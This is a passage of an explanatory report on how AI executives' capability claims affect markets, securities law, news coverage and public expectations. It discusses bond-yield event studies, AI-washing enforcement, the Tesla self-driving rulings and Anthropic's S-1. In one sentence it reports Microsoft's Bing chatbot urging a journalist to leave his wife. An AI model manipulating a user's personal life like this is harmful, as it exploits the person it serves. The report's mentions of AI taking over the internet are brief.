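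A bank that postpones a mainframe purchase because it is rushing to buy memory still has its COBOL and will probably need the mainframe later, whereas a bank that has used Claude to move its COBOL elsewhere may never buy another one. IBM's management said that demand was delayed, not lost (S&P Global, 2026), and the shares edged up after the full results. But IBM also lowered its revenue forecast for the year in those results (SiliconANGLE, *IBM cuts outlook as software and mainframe weakness weighs on results*, 2026). Executives would want to call the problem temporary whether or not it was. Better evidence would be how many postponed deals IBM closes in later quarters and how many customers switch off their mainframes.

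The July fall doesn't measure the effect of a chief executive's words either, because Krishna's blunt admission came out with the revenue figures. A listed company is legally answerable for those figures, and they would have given even investors who had never read the letter a reason to sell.

### Two days that reporters linked to leaders' words

On Tuesday 19 August 2025, Nvidia fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir nearly 10%. *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* (Nolan, 2025) names two possible causes. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report had claimed that 95% of companies investing in generative AI were seeing no return, and Altman had compared the excitement about AI to the internet bubble of the 1990s. The selling spread abroad, where SoftBank lost more than 7%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was down more than 1.2% on Wednesday morning.

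Altman had made the comparison late the previous week. Investors could have sold on Monday, so the fall on Tuesday needs a further explanation, such as the MIT report or the news stories that linked it to Altman's remark. Many investors also thought AI shares had become too expensive, and were waiting for a reason to sell.

Even a perfect measurement of that day would show little about the effect of capability claims. Altman was talking about investors getting carried away, and the MIT researchers blamed the poor returns more on how companies had introduced AI than on the quality of the models, so someone could accept both points and still expect AGI by 2030.

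Monday 14 September 2026 looks like a better test. Amodei had published the essay calling for a slowdown on the Saturday, and Altman had endorsed it, so investors could not react until the markets opened. Their message was unexpected. Associated Press' *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 3.4%, while the S&P 500 fell only 0.5% and more of its shares rose than fell. Even if Nvidia's β was as high as 2, its abnormal return was about −2.4%.

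The pattern across companies is more informative than the index. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell were down between 5% and 6% that morning, while Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, offered Roytburg an explanation: if AI stops improving quickly, the companies that build data centres can stop building and rely on those they have, but chipmakers lose the orders.

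There was other bad news that day. Oil had risen above $105 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI had put off its stock market listing until 2027. Oil and interest rates are poor explanations for why Microsoft rose while Nvidia fell, so the essay probably had some effect, but it is impossible to tell how much from one day.

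It is even harder to tell which part of the essay mattered. Amodei made a capability claim, that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet, but he also proposed slowing down. Investors who believed only the capability claim might have bought chip shares, since such a system would need many chips, while those who expected governments and companies to act on the proposal would have sold them. The fall in chip shares fits a reaction to the proposal better, but Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no laboratory had announced it would stop training models.

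### What happens across many releases

Researchers can deal with unrelated news by averaging over many events. Oil prices may rise on one date and fall on another, but the effects of such news tend to cancel out as long as the events do not systematically coincide with some other kind of news.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) took this approach in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which they revised in July 2026. They collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, then looked mainly at US government bonds. A share price depends both on the profits people expect and on how much they value money in the future. A government bond makes fixed payments, so changes in its price come mostly from changes in how much people value future money.

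A bond's *yield* is the yearly return a buyer gets at today's price, so the yield falls when the price rises. In the standard theory, news that brings transformative AI closer should push yields up. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer higher yields to attract them.

Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. Yields on long-term bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. The decline generally began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, possibly because of leaks, since some outsiders test models early.

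Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so many of the windows overlapped. To handle this, Andrews and Farboodi ran a regression in which each day before or after a release has its own average effect:

Δ*y*ₜ = Σ *a*ⱼ *N*ⱼₜ + εₜ.

Here Δ*y*ₜ is the change in the yield on day *t*, *a*ⱼ is the typical change *j* days after a release (or before it, if *j* is negative), *N*ⱼₜ is the number of releases *j* days away from day *t*, and εₜ is everything else that moved the yield. The *a*ⱼ add up to the total change over the window. The method assumes that the effects of neighbouring releases add together.

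Yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether random dates would give similar results. They drew 5,000 sets of false release dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and repeated the calculation. For ten-year bonds and a window of 15 trading days on either side, fewer than 1% of the random sets produced a result as extreme as the real one. But they had tested many bonds, and some would show extreme results by chance. After they corrected for this, the probability of such a result by chance was 3.9% for the 15-day window and 13.2% for a 30-day window. The conventional threshold is 5%, so only the 15-day result is statistically significant.

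Dividing the releases by how forecasters reacted strengthens the evidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical predicted date for general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, and for those it passed the corrected test with both windows. This makes it less likely that the release dates coincided with good weeks for bonds by chance.

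Thirty events is still a small sample. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released the first Claude and four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which moved bond prices for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis without each date in turn and got similar results. When they left out two or three dates at once, the direction of the effect stayed the same, but omitting some combinations made the result statistically insignificant.

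### Why would better AI lower bond yields?

Taken literally, the standard theory implies that each release lowered expected yearly growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points, or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in that yearly chance would total almost 3 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large, so they consider other explanations that economists have proposed.

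Three things could make bond yields fall even while the economy grew faster. AI may make shareholders richer while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less from their work and so save more. The gains may go to wealthy households, which save a large part of their income and need somewhere to put it. Or faster growth may make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, which would make its bonds safer. There is some evidence against this last explanation, because the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

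These explanations differ on whether investors expect AI to be good for most people. But in each, investors take AI seriously enough to change what they pay for a government bond, which is how Andrews and Farboodi interpret their results.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. Almost all the models in the original study were closed, meaning the company keeps the trained model on its own computers. Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Across all 47, the effect was roughly zero.

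Open and closed models use much the same technology, so investors cannot simply have been reacting to better AI. They may care about who will profit from it, or the two kinds of release may coincide with different outside news. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of AGI closer and releases that pushed them back, which is the difference Andrews and Farboodi rely on. The two studies use different models and periods, and the later version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper includes more releases from 2025. But their result is not yet secure, because it depends so much on the choice of events.

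Shares behaved somewhat differently. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved no more around releases than around random dates. Investors may have ignored the releases, or gains at some companies may have offset losses at others.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found evidence for the second possibility in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They used records of customers' use of more than 400 AI models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the companies running the models. From these they identified which shares tend to rise when AI use grows quickly. Around releases by the leading laboratories, the shares most exposed to this growth beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns reduced the gap to 0.9% and weakened the statistical evidence for it.

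The gap also appeared in weeks without a major release, at about 0.3% a week, so investors seem to learn about AI gradually as well as on launch days. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more expert than most. Still, a study of winners and losers fits what happened on 14 September better than a study of the index alone.

### Testing the words themselves

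These are all studies of model releases or product announcements. A release gives people something they can try for themselves, unlike Altman's forecast of superhuman models by 2030. Leaders also give interviews and make predictions when they launch a model, so if the share price rises that week, the rise may be due to the model or to the predictions.

The famous days are also a biased sample. Reporters who have to explain why shares fell will look for something that somebody said, and remarks followed by no market move rarely make headlines about markets. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and a collection of headlines about successful hype would have left that out. This one fall doesn't prove that boasting hurts the speaker, just as the fall of 14 September doesn't prove that warnings do.

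A fair test would select the statements before looking at prices. A researcher could list every dated forecast that a group of leaders made over several years and have people who do not know the share prices rate how bold and new each one was. The researcher would then remove forecasts that coincided with a product launch or financial results. For remarks made during trading hours, measuring price changes over only a few minutes would exclude most other news. The researcher would also have to check whether prices had moved before the remark, since leaders may speak to calm investors after a fall.

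The IBM fall was visible in a single day only because it was so big. Detecting a smaller effect would take a large sample. Suppose a chip company's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3%, and a bold forecast raises its shares by 0.5% on average. With *n* separate forecasts, the uncertainty of the estimated average (its standard error) is 3% divided by the square root of *n*. The usual standard is roughly that the effect should be twice its standard error, which would take 144 forecasts. Even then, the researcher would still miss a real effect of this size about half the time.

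The method does not work for companies that are not on the stock market. OpenAI's valuation changes when it negotiates a new funding round, and months can pass between rounds. In that time the company may have released a new model, found more customers and made many forecasts. Large investors also see financial accounts and demonstrations that the public does not, so a higher valuation might reflect those rather than anything Altman said in public.

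A researcher could watch the shares of a listed company that has invested in OpenAI, such as Microsoft, but Microsoft's share price also depends on its many other businesses. Its shares rose on the Monday morning after the weekend when Altman backed a slowdown.

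## What does the law require of claims made to investors and customers?

An investor who buys shares because of a leader's forecast can lose a lot of money when the forecast fails, but being wrong is not fraud. The main US law against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of the share markets, issued under an act of 1934. It applies to shares in private companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones. An investor who sues under it has to prove that:

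1. the statement was false when the speaker made it, or left out something that made it misleading;
2. it was *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it important;
3. the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true (lawyers call this *scienter*);
4. the investor relied on it when buying or selling;
5. the falsehood caused the investor's loss.

Investors can often prove they relied on a company's public statements without having heard them. The price of a heavily traded share reflects those statements, so courts usually presume that anyone who paid that price relied on them. To prove the loss, lawyers typically use an event study of the day the truth came out. Like economists, they have trouble separating its effect on the price from the effect of other news that day.

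Scienter, or guilty knowledge, is often the hardest part to prove. Since 1995, investors who sue have had to set out specific facts that make guilty knowledge at least as likely as an innocent explanation. They generally have to do this before they can demand the company's internal documents, so they usually lack the best evidence of what a leader believed. The SEC can demand documents before it sues, and does not have to prove reliance or loss.

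### A boast, a forecast and a statement of fact

If the head of an AI company tells investors, "Our model is revolutionary," courts call this *puffery*, praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Investors can't sue over it because nothing would prove it false. A boast loses this protection once it includes something that can be checked. Global Predictions, an investment adviser in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". This is a factual claim, even though it sounds like ordinary advertising, and the SEC (2024) found it false.

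A forecast such as "We will reach AGI by 2028" is not fraudulent just because it proves wrong. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an investor can sue over an opinion only if the speaker did not believe it, it contained a false fact, or it left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would have expected to hear. A chief executive who said 2028 after every senior researcher at the company had said 2035 might be liable for leaving that out. But disagreement inside the company is not enough alone. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* describes a 2021 ruling on Musk's goal of building 5,000 cars a week. The investors lost even though factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable.

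Listed companies have an additional protection for forecasts, known as the *safe harbor*. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* shields a company that reports regularly to the SEC from private lawsuits over a forecast if any one of these conditions holds:

- the company identified the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could make it fail;
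- the forecast was not material;
- the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

Recklessness is therefore not enough to win a case over a protected forecast. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* notes that someone making a forecast aloud can meet the first condition by referring listeners to a document that contains the warnings. This is why earnings calls tend to open with a disclaimer. Podcasts rarely do, but the speaker can still rely on the last condition.

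Lawyers disagree about whether good warnings protect even a forecast that the speaker knows to be false. Horwich concludes in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that they do, and the "or" between the safe harbor's conditions supports this reading. The SEC has urged courts judging the warnings to consider what the speaker knew about past events. A company's warning that training a model "may" take longer than planned is itself misleading if the training has already failed.

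The safe harbor does not cover a company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The U.S. Code also excludes financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules. In late 2026, the leading AI companies were in different positions under the law. *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, had listed its shares in June, that Anthropic filed for its IPO in October, and that OpenAI was expected to follow the next year. If all three had predicted that October that AGI would arrive by 2028, SpaceX could have used the safe harbor. Anthropic could not have used it for the same forecast in its IPO documents, and OpenAI could not have used it because it did not yet report to the SEC.

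The difference is less important because judges developed a similar rule. Under the *bespeaks caution* doctrine, which Securities Law Blog describes as the alternative for IPOs, specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. *Omnicare* also protects honest opinions.

"Our system works without human help" carries the most legal risk of the three sentences. It describes the present, so the safe harbor does not apply, and the company's own records will show whether it is true. The company's main defense is that the sentence is ambiguous, because "works" could mean that the system always runs without help or that it sometimes does.

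### What regulators call AI washing

Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, made almost exactly this claim to investors. A user who saw a pair of trainers on any shop's website could press "buy", and the app would supposedly choose the size, fill in the address and pay. Saniger said it could do this "without human intervention", apart from a few unusual cases. According to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the rate and called the data a trade secret.

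Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In a parallel civil case, the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that he raised more than $42 million and asks the court to order him to repay the gains, fine him, and ban him from running listed companies. These are allegations, and the law presumes Saniger innocent. If they are true, he couldn't defend his claim as ambiguous, because an automation rate of zero is inconsistent with any meaning of "works". The alleged secrecy would also be strong evidence of scienter, because someone who believed the app worked would have little reason to hide the dashboard.

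*AI washing* means overstating to investors or customers how much, or how well, a company uses AI. In March 2024, the SEC announced AI-washing settlements with two firms, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had said for years that its AI learned from clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it claimed. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

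These fines are too small to deter a company that expects a false claim to bring in millions. The threat of prison is a much better deterrent, but prosecutors need evidence of deliberate lying, and that evidence is rarely as clear as it is in the charges against Saniger.

Private lawsuits are becoming more common. The law firm Cooley (2026) counts seven AI-related securities cases in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. More companies now talk about AI, so the increase doesn't show that executives lie more often than before. Lawyers for investors also look for false statements after a share price has fallen, so an exaggeration that never hurts the price may never reach a court.

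### How courts have treated Tesla's self-driving claims

Tesla investors sued the company and Elon Musk over statements made between 2019 and 2023 about the safety, abilities and progress of its self-driving technology. A trial judge dismissed the case in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that she found most of the statements to be protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk made them. The investors amended their complaint, lost again and appealed.

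The Ninth Circuit rejected the investors' appeal in December 2025, and its decision in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) shows how closely judges read such statements. Musk had said the technology was "capable of zero intervention drives", which the investors took to mean that the car was fully autonomous. The judges disagreed because Musk had also mentioned that he still had to intervene. They read his safety claims as comparing a driver who uses the system with one who doesn't, rather than as claims that the car drives more safely than a person.

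Eight of the statements were about when full autonomy would arrive, for which Musk has given many dates. The court considered at least four of them clearly opinions, and the investors had not shown that Musk did not believe them. Tesla had told California regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which is consistent with an honest, if careless, forecast. The court also counted Tesla's warnings about delays in its favour. Musk's large share sales did not prove a motive to deceive, because he needed money to buy Twitter.

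This does not show that Musk's claims were accurate, because the judges assessed the investors' complaint and never held a trial on what the cars could do. Their ruling also does not formally count as precedent. The same panel refused to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's (2026), in *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*). By April, Tesla was asking a court to dismiss another investor suit, arguing that it had already beaten "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe (2026), in *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

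### Claims made to customers

Two weeks after the investors lost their appeal, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, decided that Tesla had broken state law by advertising with the misleading names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also quotes Tesla's website, which described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published that sentence or when the DMV made its decision.

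The department did not have to prove that anyone at Tesla meant to deceive buyers or that any buyer lost money. It also judged product names that customers would take as descriptions of the car, while the investors' case depended on the exact wording of Musk's remarks and the warnings that came with them.

The penalty was mild. An administrative judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The California DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to stop misusing the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and avoided the suspension.

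Customers who want their money back have a harder task than shareholders. A group of California buyers say Tesla misled them by claiming that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware it needed to drive itself. A trial judge let thousands of them sue together, but an appeals court reversed that decision on 16 October 2026 because they could not show that all of them had seen the claim (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). Shareholders can avoid this problem because courts presume that they relied on the share price, but car buyers have no equivalent price to point to. The appeals court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues.

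The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices. It considers a claim deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. Companies must also have reasonable evidence for an objective claim before they advertise it, so a company that says its agent completes 95% of tasks should already have test results that support that figure.

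The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the inquiry to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October the agency sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cited a source who said the agency also asked for marketing materials. Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and the inquiry may find no deception.

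### Why a figure in a filing deserves more weight

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. If the statement contains a material falsehood when the shares go on sale, buyers can sue the company without proving scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness), and usually without proving that they relied on the falsehood. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Accountants audit the annual figures, but usually not the quarterly ones.

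An executive who gives the same figure in an interview runs less legal risk, since an investor would have to prove at least recklessness. The filing therefore helps separate honest companies from bluffers, because a false figure there is riskier. US law also restricts how companies promote their shares before an offering. When Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June, its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gave neither a price nor a number of shares and stressed that it was not an offer to sell them.

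But an accurate figure can still mislead readers who don't know its definition. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research page for investors, lists revenue from the S-1 of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion for the first three quarters of 2026, about $33 billion in total. This is *recognised* revenue, which accounting rules allow a company to count once it has delivered the service. Sacra also estimates Anthropic's *annualised* revenue, or run rate, at $80 billion for the end of October. A run rate is what a company would earn in a year if its recent pace continued, so $80 billion means roughly $6.7 billion a month. Sacra lists the $80 billion under "Revenue" for 2026, where a reader could easily mistake it for the year's sales. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that some companies calculate a run rate from recent orders instead of revenue.

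Official accounting figures can mislead as well. Anthropic's accounts show a loss of about $80 billion, but the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traces the loss to notes, a form of debt, that investors could exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss.

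Auditors also have no standard definition for most measures of what AI can do. The S-1 includes a figure for the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. Liability gives the company a strong reason to count correctly, but readers still need to know what it counted as written by Claude.

The warnings in a filing need similar care. Parekh counts 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing. Because warnings protect a company in court, its lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of, including some its executives consider remote. Yet Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the most important danger, mentioning human extinction only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI mostly as a routine business matter. Amodei's September essay had been far more alarming than the filing.

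## How do claims reach the public, and do they change what people expect?

Most people will never read Anthropic's S-1 or one of Amodei's essays. They hear about them from the news, social media or someone at work, usually after a journalist has chosen which sentence to report. Researchers were already counting whose statements journalists chose to report several years before ChatGPT.

### Whose words make the news

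*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a 2018 study by Oxford's Reuters Institute for journalism research, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers.

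Rasmus Nielsen, who worked on the study, describes the last figure differently in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, where he writes that industry supplied 33% of the *unique sources*. A chief executive quoted in fifty articles could count fifty times under the first description but only once under Nielsen's. Under either description, industry's share was almost twice that of academics.

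These counts show that companies largely set the agenda, but not how much the articles exaggerated, because a story about a new phone can be accurate and even sceptical. The evidence on exaggeration comes from the team's closer reading, which found that journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem.

Quoting more academics would help less than it seems, because the press disproportionately mentions those with industry ties. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted mentions in major outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations, so the press was not simply following scientific reputation. Press attention may partly explain the industry ties, however,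 since companies like to hire professors who are already famous.

The same researchers interviewed British technology journalists, who explained why a few people dominate coverage. Finding a new expert takes time and may not produce a usable quote, so reporters go back to people who speak well. Some also take quotes from other outlets' articles and rewrite the text around them. Huang's AGI claim of March 2026 could be repeated without Fridman's definition in this way, because a reporter who copies the quote may never have heard the podcast.

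People in the industry often complain of the opposite bias, toward negative coverage. Nielsen cites computer scientists who find the coverage relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots, and the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented an "AI panic" in some of the press. But when Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies, they found that most reported largely positive coverage with an economic slant. Both complaints can be fair, because a newspaper can cover every new product favorably and also run frightening stories about the distant future. The same person may be the source of both kinds of story, as Altman often is.

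Most of that research predates ChatGPT. A more recent count comes from Carma, a media monitoring company whose reports also advertise its services. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* analyzes 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. Chief executives made up 43% of the top commentators. Among AI leaders, Altman had 33% of the coverage, Musk 27%, Huang 13% and Amodei 4%. Carma rated 57% of overall coverage as positive, with peaks around model launches, conferences and big investments.

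Carma's summary doesn't explain how it chose the articles or judged their tone, so small differences in its figures mean little. But the concentration on Altman and Musk is too large to depend on those choices. To people who judge the industry's forecasts from the news, the two men's opinions will seem more typical than they are.

### How journalists helped to promote ChatGPT

In *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, Bareis (2026) studied how claims change on their way to readers, which counting articles can't show. Bareis read the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 well-known technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles, all from November 2022 to August 2024.

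OpenAI's page invited visitors to "Ask me anything!", although the first ChatGPT had no internet access and often gave made-up answers. Bareis thinks the invitation encouraged people to treat a text generator as a source of knowledge. The makers of Gemini, Le Chat and WatsonX chose more sober designs, so a company could launch a chatbot without promising that it could answer anything.

Famous people then competed to make more dramatic claims about AI. Musk called ChatGPT "scary good" and wrote that dangerously strong AI was not far off, while Bill Gates announced a new age. When users discovered that chatbots could behave strangely, reporters covered that too. The Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Bareis argues that both the praise and the alarm kept people reading because they made the machine seem powerful.

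Bareis found that the Times wrote about a battle or an arms race between technology giants more than the heads of those companies did, which suggests that reporters don't always just repeat leaders' hype. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the Times that it sometimes concerned him when people used the word "race".

Bareis selected the 86 articles by hand from several hundred search results and interpreted them alone, so another reader might find different themes. A bigger weakness is that Bareis defines hype as the promotion of something "exaggerated and implausible", and so assumes that the claims were excessive, much as Belsunces Gonçalves does with AGI. Some claims were excessive, but others seem more plausible now than they did in 2022. Bareis also writes that the promoters do not care whether what they say is true. Public statements can't establish indifference to the truth, and the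 documents from Musk's lawsuit suggest that at least some of OpenAI's founders took AGI seriously in private.

ChatGPT had 100 million users by February 2023, and they could judge it for themselves. Press coverage brought in new users, who gave reporters more to write about, so nobody can tell from the articles alone how much of the excitement came from the coverage rather than the product.

### "CEO said a thing!"

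Critics of technology journalism use the phrase "CEO said a thing!" for stories in which a reporter repeats an executive's words without checking them. Marcus's *CEO said a thing!* recommends a scathing guide to the genre by the freelance journalist Karl Bode, written as rules for reporters who want to practise it. Bode thinks these stories only look like journalism, because their writers have no interest in context that would spoil the story.

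A reader of Marcus's post agreed about the problem but suggested a more ordinary cause. A headline in which a chief executive promises something exciting gets more clicks than one that adds "but it probably won't happen", and the reporter can write the story faster. The interviews with British journalists support this explanation, since several had traffic targets and little time.

In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, says reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says coverage lacks follow-up on whether the product worked, whether people adopted it and whether it solved a problem. By the time anyone could answer these questions, newsrooms have moved on to the next launch.

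Bode and Marcus criticise selected examples, and neither measures how common they are. Counterexamples are easy to find. When Huang said in March that AGI had been achieved, Kahn's article included Fridman's definition of AGI and Huang's qualification. In September, Fortune reported that Huang had changed the number of chips in his post about Astra. When Huang attacked the motives of AI doomsayers, Hong also reported Huang's admission that he didn't know what their motives were.

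An executive's words can also be news in themselves. When Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, the public had a reason to know that day, before anyone could find out whether he meant it. The same is true of some capability claims, since Altman has seen models that no reporter can test. A newspaper can report such a claim on the day and still help its readers judge it by adding:

- the definition the speaker used, in the headline if the claim depends on it;
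- what the speaker gains if people believe the claim;
- a result from outside the company, with its date and the version of the model;
- what the speaker predicted before, and what happened;
- a second article, some months later, on whether the product did what the speaker promised.

The first item doesn't have to make a story dull. A headline in March could have read "Huang says AI can build a billion-dollar company, if only briefly", which would still have been startling, and readers would have known what he meant.

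The date in the third item matters because test results become outdated quickly, as those on ARC-AGI did in 2026. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow that a healthy press should concentrate on what is possible now. This is good advice for product reviews, but reporters who followed it strictly would leave unexamined the industry's forecasts, which attract much of the money.

### Does reading a forecast change anyone's mind?

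Forecasts would matter less if readers ignored them. People who follow AI news have different expectations from people who don't, but the two groups also differ in age, education and work, so comparing them won't show how the news affected those expectations. An experiment can, because the researcher randomly assigns what each person reads.

In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran an experiment with 2,440 US adults. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would bring job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no date.

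According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), experts in each text predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

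Forecasts with earlier dates did not generally increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies, and the 2026 group was not the most worried. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found somewhat more concern about unemployment caused by technology than in the control group, but no change in what people wanted the government to do.

Taken separately, only the 2060 text raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable. This is plausible, but the results don't prove that the 2060 text raised worry more than the 2026 and 2030 texts did. Its effect may have been just above the threshold for significance and theirs just below it.

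Some arithmetic shows how easily that can happen. Suppose the four groups were of equal size, with 610 people each, and half of the control group answered yes to a yes-or-no question. The standard error of the difference between two groups is

√[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/610 + 1/610)] ≈ 2.9 percentage points.

A forecast would have to change the answers of nearly 6% of its readers for the effect to be detected by the usual standard of twice the standard error. Combining the three forecast groups lowers that threshold to a little under 5%. A scale with several steps can detect smaller changes than a yes-or-no question, but this experiment could still have missed a modest effect. Its results make a large effect unlikely, at least for a single short text.

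News coverage repeats claims over a long period. By March 2024, participants, including the control group, had been hearing about ChatGPT for 16 months, so Menon and Zhang measured the effect of one more forecast on top of all the earlier ones. If the earlier forecasts had already changed people's minds, the experiment would have found little effect even though coverage as a whole had a large one. Participants also answered right after reading, and nobody asked them again months later, so the results don't show whether repetition gradually reduces doubt.

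The speakers in the texts were unnamed experts. A forecast from Altman might have more effect because people recognise him, or less because they know he sells AI. To find out, a researcher could show three groups the same forecast, attributed to Altman for one, to an independent scientist for another and to nobody in particular for the third. The experiment would be worth repeating with a warning, since a chief executive may be more convincing when he says his product is dangerous than when he praises it.

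Menon and Zhang also asked mainly about jobs. A participant could read the text, accept that AI will soon write excellent software, and still expect to keep their job because their employer is slow to change. That person's view of AI's abilities would have changed a lot without changing their answers about jobs.

### What does the public expect?

Surveys can show how far the public is from believing leaders' claims, though they can't isolate the effect of those claims. In August 2026, Anthropic, whose chief executive makes some of the boldest claims, asked its own staff and the public most of the same questions. The table gives the main results from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) and from a detailed Korean summary of that report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026).

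| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
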